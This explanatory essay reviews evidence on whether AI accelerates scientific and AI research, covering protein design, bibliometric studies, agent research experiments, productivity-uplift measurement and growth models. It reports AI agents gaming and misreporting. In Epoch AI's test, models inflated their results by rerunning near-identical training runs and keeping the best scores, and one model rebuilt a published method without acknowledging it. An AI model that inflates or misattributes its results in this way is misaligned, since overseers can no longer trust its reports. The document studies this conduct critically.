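A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. In a contest that began in 1994, laboratories try to predict the shapes of proteins before the organisers release the real ones. According to Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?*, the top scores were around 60% in the 2010s, and AlphaFold2 averaged in the high 80s to low 90s in 2020. By then, researchers had determined about 170,000 structures by experiment over 50 years. There are now more than 200 million predicted structures, over a thousand times as many.

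AlphaFold has not made drug discovery a thousand times as fast, because the other steps are still a bottleneck. It did not change how biologists make proteins in the laboratory, as Iyer notes, but it helps them decide which experiments are worth doing.

But speeding up one step can also improve later ones. If better knowledge of protein shapes raised the share of candidate drugs that succeed in clinical trials from 10% to 12%, the same number of trials would yield 20% more drugs. That could be worth far more than the time saved in finding the shapes. Success rates in trials are therefore the main evidence of what AlphaFold has done for medicine, and they take many years to observe.

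AlphaFold was trained for one task. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five target proteins. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds.

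This is good evidence that general methods can reach some experimental problems, although the general model relied partly on specialised biology models to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose the candidates. Binding is also one of the easier properties to test. A protein that binds its target may still be unsafe, break down too quickly in the body, or have no effect on the disease.

### More papers, fewer topics

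Case studies like these can't show how AI affects science as a whole. To study that, Hao and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) analysed 41 million natural science papers, using a language model to identify AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts. *AI won't fix a broken system* (Requarth, 2026) summarises the results. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, which implies roughly 1.6 times as many citations per paper. But AI use was associated with a fall of nearly 5% in the range of topics scientists studied collectively and 22% in their engagement with one another's work.

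The threefold difference compares scientists who adopted AI with those who didn't, so it doesn't estimate what AI would do for an average scientist. Large, well-funded laboratories publish more with or without AI, and they can more easily afford computers and people who know how to use them. Suppose 200 scientists in large laboratories each publish nine papers a year, and 800 in small ones each publish two. If 60% of the first group and 10% of the second adopt AI, and it has no effect on their output, the adopters will still average 6.2 papers a year and the others 2.7.

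How researchers count AI users can also exaggerate the difference. Suppose 5% of papers use AI, at random, and a scientist counts as a user after one such paper. Someone with two papers has about a 10% chance of being counted, while someone with 20 has a 64% chance. Researchers could separate the effect of AI from these differences by following the same scientists before and after they adopt it or, better, by giving access to a random half of those who want it.

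Requarth suggests a more direct explanation than selection for the narrowing of topics: AI tools need large datasets, so they draw scientists towards questions with plentiful data. A narrower range need not reduce the value of research, since effort could be moving from many minor topics to a few important ones. But scientists who choose a topic because it has data are not choosing it for its importance, and Requarth notes that some of the most important questions may have little data.

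Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared papers instead of scientists. They searched for AI keywords in papers from 2004 to 2024, used language models to remove false matches, and excluded papers that only discussed AI. They then compared the remaining papers, about 700,000 that used AI, with 430,000 that did not, controlling for field, year, number of authors and several other features.

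Papers that used AI were 16 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of sources, and 10 points more likely to be in the top tenth for citations over ten years. They were only 5 points more likely to introduce a phrase that later papers reused, which is how Ding and colleagues measured new ideas. Before the adjustments, they were slightly less likely to introduce one.

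The results also depended on how scientists used AI:

| Use of AI | Top tenth for unusual combinations | Introduced a reused phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an existing AI model | +19 points | +2 points |
| Adapting a model to a problem in the field | +12 points | +10 points |
| Developing new AI methods | +10 points | not the highest or lowest |

The high score for unusual combinations may partly come from how the measure works. A materials scientist who uses a neural network will probably cite a computer science paper, and few other papers in materials science cite the same pair of journals. The paper then counts as unusual even if its question is ordinary. This also helps explain how AI papers can look original while the range of topics narrows. If 100 groups apply the same type of model to the same type of data, each paper may combine two distant fields, yet all 100 may be about one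 topic.

Ding and colleagues describe associations rather than effects, and their study also has a selection problem, because strong research groups may be more likely both to use AI and to write highly cited papers. Neither study shows that AI makes the results themselves more valuable, since citations are at best a rough guide to that value.

### Whether agents can invent a new training method

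AI research requires no manual lab work, so it is a good place to test whether reasoning and computing are enough when experiments matter. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

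Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method achieved about 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models also reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores, so random variation made their methods look useful. If a method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will typically be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method has not changed. In its notes, Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone who relied on such a system would have to check its results, which would use up some of the time it saved.

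Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the method but stopped after several failed experiments. The models therefore had difficulty making the right idea work even when they had it. However, the test covers only one human method, and another might have been easier or harder to match.

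### Research questions without a score

Epoch AI's test gave the models a number to improve, but researchers often have to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to a leading conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, and further money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers.

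One paper scored 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents failed mainly because of poor judgement. They started with ideas similar to the human authors' but rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that their papers were not good enough, they added caveats instead of trying something else.

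Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, but more capable models have appeared since. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate over self-improving AI, and say they sought collaborators who did not all share it.

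Other evidence also suggests that agents are weaker at choosing what to do than at doing it. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, tested agents on 152 papers that a leading conference had selected for talks. At each stage of the research, an agent received what the authors had at that point and tried to produce what they had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, agents scored 0.65 for writing up the findings, 0.36 for designing the experiments and 0.29 for the best of their research ideas.

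These scores measure resemblance to human work, so an agent with a better idea than the human researchers had would score badly. Most of the tests also used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model chosen because it could not have seen the papers. The type of idea is more informative than the score. In a sample of 20, the agents formed 17 of their ideas by combining parts of the papers they were given, while none of the corresponding human ideas were formed this way.

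In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two AI reviewers gave the papers average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. Even a carefully run experiment teaches people little if its answer is predictable.

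### Small gains that add up

Agents do much better when they can score each attempt quickly. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

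This is a striking result on important problems, but people had already identified the ten failures and found ways to measure them, which is often much of the research. A better score on a test of deception also doesn't guarantee that a model is more honest outside the test.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance in the shortest time. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4, or about 4% per record on average. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) lists three records set by AI systems, which cut the time by 0.9%, 1.3% and 1.6%. Together they cut it by less than 4%, which is less than the average single record did.

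The largest human contributions were much bigger. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* quotes an analysis by the economist Tom Cunningham and reports that a new optimizer called Muon cut the time by 21%. Matching that would take about 14 improvements of 1.6%. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because Muon came in 2024, when there was more left to improve. But developers have also used Muon well beyond the competition, to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The AI systems mostly made existing calculations run more efficiently on particular hardware. The speedrun doesn't measure how widely an improvement applies or how much money it saves elsewhere, so it understates the difference in research value.

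Cunningham compares an agent to a robot that picks all the apples up to a certain height and then stops. A stronger model can reach higher, but running the same model for twice as long adds little. If this is right, each new model brings a burst of easy gains, after which progress depends on people again.

A larger experiment in August 2026 partly supports this idea. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap. It saved 280 steps on the first day, then slowed sharply, taking about another week to save 284 more.

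None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Most had similar ideas, and the best agents experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, went back to ideas that had failed under earlier conditions, and removed changes that no longer helped. Fable 5 saved 31 steps with a late change that it was testing for the second time. Prime Intellect made it hard to benefit from luck by counting a record only if the average of eight runs was good enough.

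These abilities have improved quickly. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun records even with detailed hints. The kind of improvement agents make also seems to be changing. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar contest for image recognition, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made marginal changes, such as shortening the training schedule, whereas Fable added innovations to the best existing solution.

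### When one change supplies most of the gain

Agents sometimes make most of their progress in one step. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had ten models write and improve programs for 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or playing Pong. Among the runs that made any progress, the first improvement supplied 69% of the total gain on average and 91% in the median run.

Zheng and colleagues divided the agents' changes into two types. A parameter change alters only numbers in the program, such as how hard to push the pole, while a structural change alters its logic.

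| | Structural changes | Parameter changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that improved the program | 33.1% | 34.6% |
| Attempts that supplied at least a quarter of the run's gain | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Median share of the run's gain, among successful attempts | 9.3% | 1.4% |

The two types of change succeeded about equally often, but structural changes, which alter the logic, were more than five times as likely to bring a large gain. An agent guided only by its success rate would have no reason to prefer either type, and would miss most of the benefit of structural changes.

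These gains are so concentrated partly because the agents started with poor programs, which scored 0.20 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The best model raised this to 0.73. The first sensible strategy could therefore bring a large improvement. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people had made dozens of improvements before AI systems contributed, so only small gains were easy to find. The same agent could produce either pattern, depending on how much work people had already done on the problem.

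### Judging which research is worth doing

If AI could recognise valuable research, it could produce many ideas and keep the best. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested this ability with TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, a model had to choose the proposal that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing.

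With only 92 pairs, random guessing would often score between 45% and 55%, and occasionally 60%, so the best model was probably better than chance, but not by much. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, they scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. By then, models of the same generation were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so skill at solving problems doesn't guarantee skill at choosing them.

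TASTE measures agreement with experts, who disagree with one another and can be wrong about which proposals will succeed. A model could have better judgement than the experts and still score badly. Testing whether it does have better judgement would mean carrying out both proposals in many pairs and comparing the results, which would cost far more than asking experts for their opinions.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a related weakness. Their AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human experts later found, but listed the most serious ones alongside minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. The experiment also cannot show whether the AI reviewers could recognise a good paper, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

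### Value, novelty or ease of measurement

AI's successes and failures in this kind of research could reflect how valuable the problems are, how new the solutions have to be, or how easily an agent can measure success. The main tests differ in the last two respects:

| Task | Can the agent score its attempts? | Does it need a new method? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing ten known AI failures | yes | not necessarily | agents beat experienced researchers' ideas |
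| Cutting the steps to train a small model | yes | no | best agent closed 82% of the gap to the human record |
| Inventing a training method | yes, but scores are noisy | yes | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain |
| Answering two open research questions | no | yes | both papers rejected |
| Choosing the better research proposal | no | no | at best slightly better than chance |

Ease of measurement explains much of this pattern, but not all of it. Fable 5 could score its attempts in both the speedrun and Epoch AI's test, yet it did very well in the speedrun and failed in the test. A lack of computing power doesn't explain the failure, since it had 3,000 GPU-hours in the test and used at most about 1,700 in its best speedrun. In the speedrun, it could combine many known techniques and keep each small gain, while Epoch AI's test compared it with a single new idea that worked well.

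Novelty alone doesn't explain the pattern either. AI has settled famous mathematical questions that needed more than a series of small adjustments. But a computer can check those answers exactly, while a training experiment is slow, and one programming error or unlucky run can make a good idea look bad. New methods therefore seem hardest for AI to find when each attempt is slow and its result is unclear.

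None of these tests measured the value of the problems, so they can't show that AI avoids valuable ones. A problem's value may still be indirectly connected to whether AI can solve it. An agent can measure a 1% improvement in training speed within hours, but people only learned how useful Muon was after other developers had adopted it. A laboratory can test whether a protein binds long before anyone knows whether it cures a disease. If the most valuable results tend to take longest to recognise, a method that depends on quick measurement will reach less of the value than its success rate suggests.

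How much this limits AI research depends on how far developers can get with measurable improvements alone, which Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows. Evidence from inside one company is more favourable to AI than the tests are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a November report by METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It found no sign yet of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

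The two kinds of evidence are compatible if people supply the judgement that agents lack. In its *Technical primer* of November 30, Britain's AI Security Institute writes that AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. An agent that fails when working alone for six days can still be very useful to a researcher who stops it after five hours and tells it to try something else.

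## From hours saved to value gained

If AI cuts the time a researcher needs to make a chart from an hour to six minutes, it saves 54 minutes. The value this adds to the week's research depends on how the researcher uses that time. They could spend it on the main problem or on making nine more unneeded charts. Most estimates of what AI does for research still start from hours saved, because it is far easier to time a task than to estimate the value of a finding.

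Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a short METR paper, work out what the hours can reveal about the value.

### Three measures of uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises someone's productivity. "Old tasks" are the ones a person would do in a typical week without AI, and "new tasks" are the ones the same person does once AI is available, whether or not each of them uses it. Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours that one unit of a task takes before and after AI, and let x₀ and x₁ be the amounts of it that the person does before and after. Adding up over all tasks,

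uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

If u is the value of a set of tasks, then

uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

Under assumptions discussed below, Cunningham and Whitfill prove that

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on a main problem and 10 on side analyses, such as extra plots and robustness checks. AI makes the side analyses ten times as fast but doesn't speed up work on the main problem. The same work now takes 31 hours instead of 40, so the uplift on old tasks is 40/31, or about 1.29.

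But the researcher still works 40 hours. If they still spend 10 of those hours on side analyses, they complete ten times as many. Without AI, the new week's work would take 30 + 100 = 130 hours, so the uplift on new tasks is 130/40, or 3.25.

To find the uplift in value, we need to know what the analyses are worth. Suppose that

value = main^0.75 × side^0.25

The researcher does the same amount of main work and ten times as much side analysis, so value rises by a factor of 10^0.25, or 1.78. With this formula, the 30–10 split is the best use of the week however fast the side analyses become. Without AI, the researcher would have to work 71 hours to produce the same value.

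So from the same week, one could claim that AI has made the researcher 29%, 78% or 225% more productive. The gap between these measures widens as AI gets faster. If the side analyses were only twice as fast, the three measures would be 1.14, 1.19 and 1.25. At 100 times as fast, they would be 1.33, 3.16 and 25.75.

Where value falls between the two bounds depends on how well extra side analyses can make up for a lack of main work, which the bottleneck parameter θ describes in Benjamin Jones's model. The formula above corresponds to a θ of zero. For other values of θ, the researcher would divide the week differently:

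| How well side analyses replace main work | Hours on side analyses with AI | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (fixed proportions) | 1.3 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Poorly (θ = −1) | 3.8 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| Moderately (θ = 0) | 10 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 3.25 |
| Well (θ = 0.5) | 31 | 1.29 | 3.25 | 7.92 |

The old-task measure is the same in every row because it ignores what people do with the time they save.

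### Why value lies between the other two

The lower bound holds because the researcher can always repeat the old week's work. With AI that takes 31 hours, and the remaining nine are enough to do 29% more of everything. If 29% more of everything is worth 29% more, value must rise by at least 29%, because any other plan the researcher prefers must be worth even more.

The upper bound comes from an option the researcher turned down before AI. Without AI, the new week's work would have taken 130 hours, so the same mix of work, scaled down to 40/130, would have fitted into the old week. The researcher could have chosen that mix and didn't, so the old week was worth at least 40/130 as much as the new one. Value has therefore risen by a factor of at most 130/40, or 3.25.

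Economists have long used the same reasoning for the cost of living. The hours a task takes are like a price, and the working week is like an income. When some prices fall, a statistician can compare the old and new costs of either the basket households used to buy (a Laspeyres index) or the basket they buy now (a Paasche index). The Laspeyres index understates how much better off households are, because they could switch to the goods that became cheaper. The Paasche index overstates it, because households would have bought fewer of those goods at the old prices. In 1924, Konüs showed that the true index lies between the two.

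The proof assumes that people divide their time to get the most value, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. Neither is certain in research. If AI made the side analyses only twice as fast, but the researcher enjoyed them enough to spend 30 hours a week on them, the uplift on new tasks would be 1.75, but the value of the week's work would fall by 31%. In a companion note, METR says that people may use AI today even when it makes them less productive, because they expect to get better at it, and that there is no standard way to divide work into tasks. METR warns that such complications could even reverse the ranking.

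The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value, which is false when only the best idea matters. If the values of ideas follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 3, 1.78 times as many attempts raise the value of the typical best idea by only 21%, which is below the supposed minimum of 29%.

Cunningham and Whitfill offer a second definition that avoids this difficulty by comparing the hours needed to reach the same level of value with and without AI. In the example, the ratio is still 1.78, because the researcher would need 71 hours without AI to match 40 hours with it. AI would then be worth 31 extra hours a week to the researcher, even if those hours produced an idea only 21% better.

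### Cadillac tasks

Cunningham and Whitfill use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. One of the two began building personal apps once an AI coding agent could produce a working app from a single request. Earlier tools had also cut the time, but not by enough to make the apps worth the effort. An app that would once have taken months now takes minutes. He had built almost none before, which suggests that the apps were never worth much to him and that he gained less than the time saved would imply.

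A research group's dashboard might take 40 hours to build by hand and one hour with AI, and having it might be worth three hours of the researcher's time, so nobody would have built it before AI. AI saves 39 hours compared with building it by hand, but the researcher is better off by only two.

Economists can draw this as a demand curve, which shows how much of a task people do depending on how long it takes. The value gained when the task gets faster is the area under the curve between the old and new times. The old-task measure approximates that area with a rectangle based on the old quantity, and the new-task measure uses a rectangle based on the new quantity. For a Cadillac task, the curve is L-shaped because people do almost none of the task until it takes very little time, and then they do a great deal. The new-task measure can therefore overestimate the value gained by an arbitrarily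 large factor.

A few hours of such work can account for most of an estimate. If an academic spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build by hand, and AI doesn't affect the other 36 hours, the uplift on new tasks is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

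However, not every new task is a Cadillac task. If nobody did a task before AI, we know only that it was worth less than the time it would have taken. A proof might be worth 40 years of a mathematician's time but take 50 years to find, so nobody attempts it. If AI then finds the proof in a week, the gain is almost 40 years, and the new-task measure of 50 years is only a quarter too high. The dashboard and the proof look alike in a record of hours. In a field where value is heavy-tailed, a few proofs like this could be worth more than all the dashboards together, so estimates of research uplift need some judgement of value that doesn't come from the hours.

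### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure speed, or uplift on new tasks, METR asked how long their recent tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI an employer would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI.

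The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on the question. These are close to the 3.25 and 1.78 in the worked example, but the match is a coincidence and isn't evidence for the example's value formula. METR had expected an even larger gap because it thought many people would have moved into quick, low-value tasks.

The answers to the three value questions should have agreed more closely. Someone who says AI doubles the value of their work should also say they would have produced half as much value without it, but the medians for those two questions differed noticeably. METR also reviewed the seven respondents who gave a figure of 10 or more on at least two value questions. It could see public results from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

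The sample may also be skewed, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains, or they may have overcorrected.

Respondents also estimated their uplift in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR was running a trial in early 2025, so the 1.3 estimate can be compared with a measurement, at least for one kind of work.

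### Trials that fix the tasks in advance

Earlier field studies found that AI raised programmers' output by 14% to 51%, measured in lines of code or completed changes. AI can raise these counts without raising productivity, by writing longer code or by leading people to split one change into several. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) therefore had sixteen developers list their tasks before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers chose 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years.

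The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their uplift was about 0.84, but they thought it was 1.25. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

In Cunningham and Whitfill's model, AI never makes a task slower, because people can choose not to use it. The developers had that choice too, but some must have used AI on tasks where it slowed them down. So they can't have known how much it helped, although the model assumes people do. If researchers misjudge AI in the same way, they may also move their time towards the wrong tasks.

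The trial comes close to measuring uplift on old tasks, but the developers knew when they listed their tasks that they might have AI for any of them, and could have favoured tasks that suited it. The result is also limited to people who knew their code extremely well and to tools from early 2025. A researcher using an unfamiliar programming language in 2026 could see a very different effect.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

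METR considers these figures very weak evidence, and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose this developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one of these 20-hour tasks. All ten would take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, an uplift of 1.9. If the developer leaves out the last task, the measured uplift is 1. The right figure depends on whether the developer would have done the 20-hour task before AI. If so, it is an old task, and the trial misses a real saving. If not, it doesn't belong in a measure of old tasks, and its value could be anywhere from slight to nearly 20 hours of work.

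### From conversations to a national estimate

One can also estimate uplift from records of what people do with AI. In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Tamkin and McCrory had Claude read 100,000 anonymised conversations and judge how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken a professional without it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by 80%, which makes the work five times as fast.

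METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) uses a similar method, dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with it. In the research week above, this factor would be 10 if it covered only the side analyses, because the transcripts don't include the 30 hours that the researcher works without AI.

Tamkin and McCrory avoid this problem by weighting their estimates by how the whole workforce spends its time. They use O*NET, an American catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and combine the savings with Hulten's theorem. The theorem says that when a task becomes slightly cheaper, total productivity rises by the task's share of all costs multiplied by the proportional saving. For larger savings, economists often use the logarithm of the speed-up. METR condenses the calculation to a single line. People regularly use Claude for about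 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, so the gain is

0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.177

or roughly 17%. Strictly, 0.177 is the logarithm of the uplift, which is itself 1.19. Spread over ten years, this is the increase of 1.8% a year in American labour productivity that Tamkin and McCrory report, and it would double the recent rate of growth.

The logarithm rests on the assumption that when a task takes 1% less time, people do about 1% more of it, so they keep spending the same time on it, as the researcher did. For the research week, the formula gives 0.25 × ln 10, or 0.58, which is the logarithm of 1.78. If people instead did the same tasks as before, making 11% of their work five times as fast would raise productivity by about 10%. Measured on the tasks they do after the speedup, the gain would be 44%.

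METR thinks the 17% estimate is probably too high, even though the use of weights from old tasks might suggest it is cautious. Each O*NET entry covers a group of tasks, but the fivefold speed-up comes only from those that people brought to Claude. For example, one entry covers preparing reports, memos, letters and other documents. Claude may be five times as fast at turning supplied material into a memo, but it may not save as much time on a letter about a sensitive staffing decision. If only a fifth of the old work in each group gained the full speed-up and the rest gained nothing, the estimate would fall from 17% to about 3.5%.

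People may also write more of the memos that Claude does well and fewer of the others, while spending the same number of hours on documents. The speed-up in the transcripts could then be very large even if the gain in value were very small, and the data would not reveal the difference. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues later tried different assumptions about how easily people substitute one task for another in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. According to METR, though, the report still treats every task in an O*NET group as equally sped up.

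Tamkin and McCrory point out that they couldn't see the time people spent checking or rewriting Claude's work after the conversation ended. Claude's time estimates are also imperfect. When it estimated how long real software tasks had taken, its rankings had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. It assumes AI won't improve for ten years, and it leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of scientific discovery. Tamkin and McCrory call innovation the engine of economic growth, so the second omission could matter more than all the errors in the timings.

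### What growth forecasts assume about research

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025, first circulated in 2024) also uses Hulten's theorem, but estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. Tamkin and McCrory's figure is about 1.1% every year. Since both use the same theorem, the sixteenfold difference comes from their inputs, mainly how much of the economy's work AI affects and how much it saves on that work.

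Acemoglu explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI will change how science is done, because he thinks large advances of this kind seem unlikely within ten years. The 0.66% is therefore not evidence that AI will do little for research. In Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that if many of the gains came in years 10 to 15, the paper would be misleading even if it were literally correct. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI is already changing how economies produce knowledge.

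In mathematics, Acemoglu's assumption lasted about two years. It may be more accurate as a forecast of productivity, since a theorem proved in 2026 could easily take more than a decade to affect what factories and hospitals produce.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) do include research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks, and the resulting growth pays for more research, which improves the machines. They call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, compared with the −1 that Benjamin Jones uses for research.

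With links that weak, even unlimited speed on some tasks achieves little. Software accounts for about 2% of American output, and if AI made all of it infinitely productive, output would rise by 2% at most. If AI did the same for cognitive work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth. These calculations hold research fixed. When Jones and Tonetti let automation produce new ideas, the outcome depends on how fast machines improve. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040.

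The figures are still preliminary. Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) had already raised the faster forecast for 2040 to 13% in slides for a talk in May.

The model makes two strong assumptions about research. The first is that ideas get much harder to find, so each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same rate. The second is that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI can't automate it any earlier than it automates nursing or construction. If mathematicians and programmers get capable AI long before builders do, the model will show the effects on research too late. But Jones points out, in a working paper with the same title as the talk, that people must still decide which hypothesis to test. AI agents' failures in open-ended research fit this point well.

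Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that weak links hold back growth in the model mainly because people still have to do those tasks. The essay predicts that general-purpose robots will be able to do them around 2030. Human labour would then stop being the constraint, and growth could reach at least 30% by 2040. Most of this disagreement is about when the robots will arrive. The essay extrapolates from AI's progress on cognitive tasks to physical ones, which is a large step.

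Erdil and Barnett (2025) question whether research matters so much. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they estimate that research and development (R&D) produced only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. In official statistics, private R&D accounts for 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. They estimate that public R&D, which is much smaller but has larger spillovers, adds about as much. Together, the two account for 0.4 of the 1.9 percentage points of annual growth. About half of the growth came from capital deepening (giving each worker more equipment), and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job.

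Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work throughout the economy. They also expect research to be hard to automate fully, because much of it isn't reasoning. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists.

Even a 20% share of growth is substantial. If AI doubled the contribution of research, and the new ideas came into use at once, productivity would be about 4% higher after ten years. That is six times Acemoglu's upper limit for the gain from everything else AI does. Research would also remain a good investment. Jones and Summers's return of $13 on each dollar of R&D assumed that research causes all growth, and a fifth of that return is still more than $2.60.

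The 20% also depends on how one divides credit between contributions that need each other. When a factory buys better robots, much of the gain appears in the statistics as capital deepening, although somebody had to invent the robots. Without new ideas, companies would eventually have enough of every existing machine, and buying more would add little. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that the data may understate research's contribution, but they argue that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, a given percentage increase in R&D spending would raise output only about half as much as the same percentage increase in labour.

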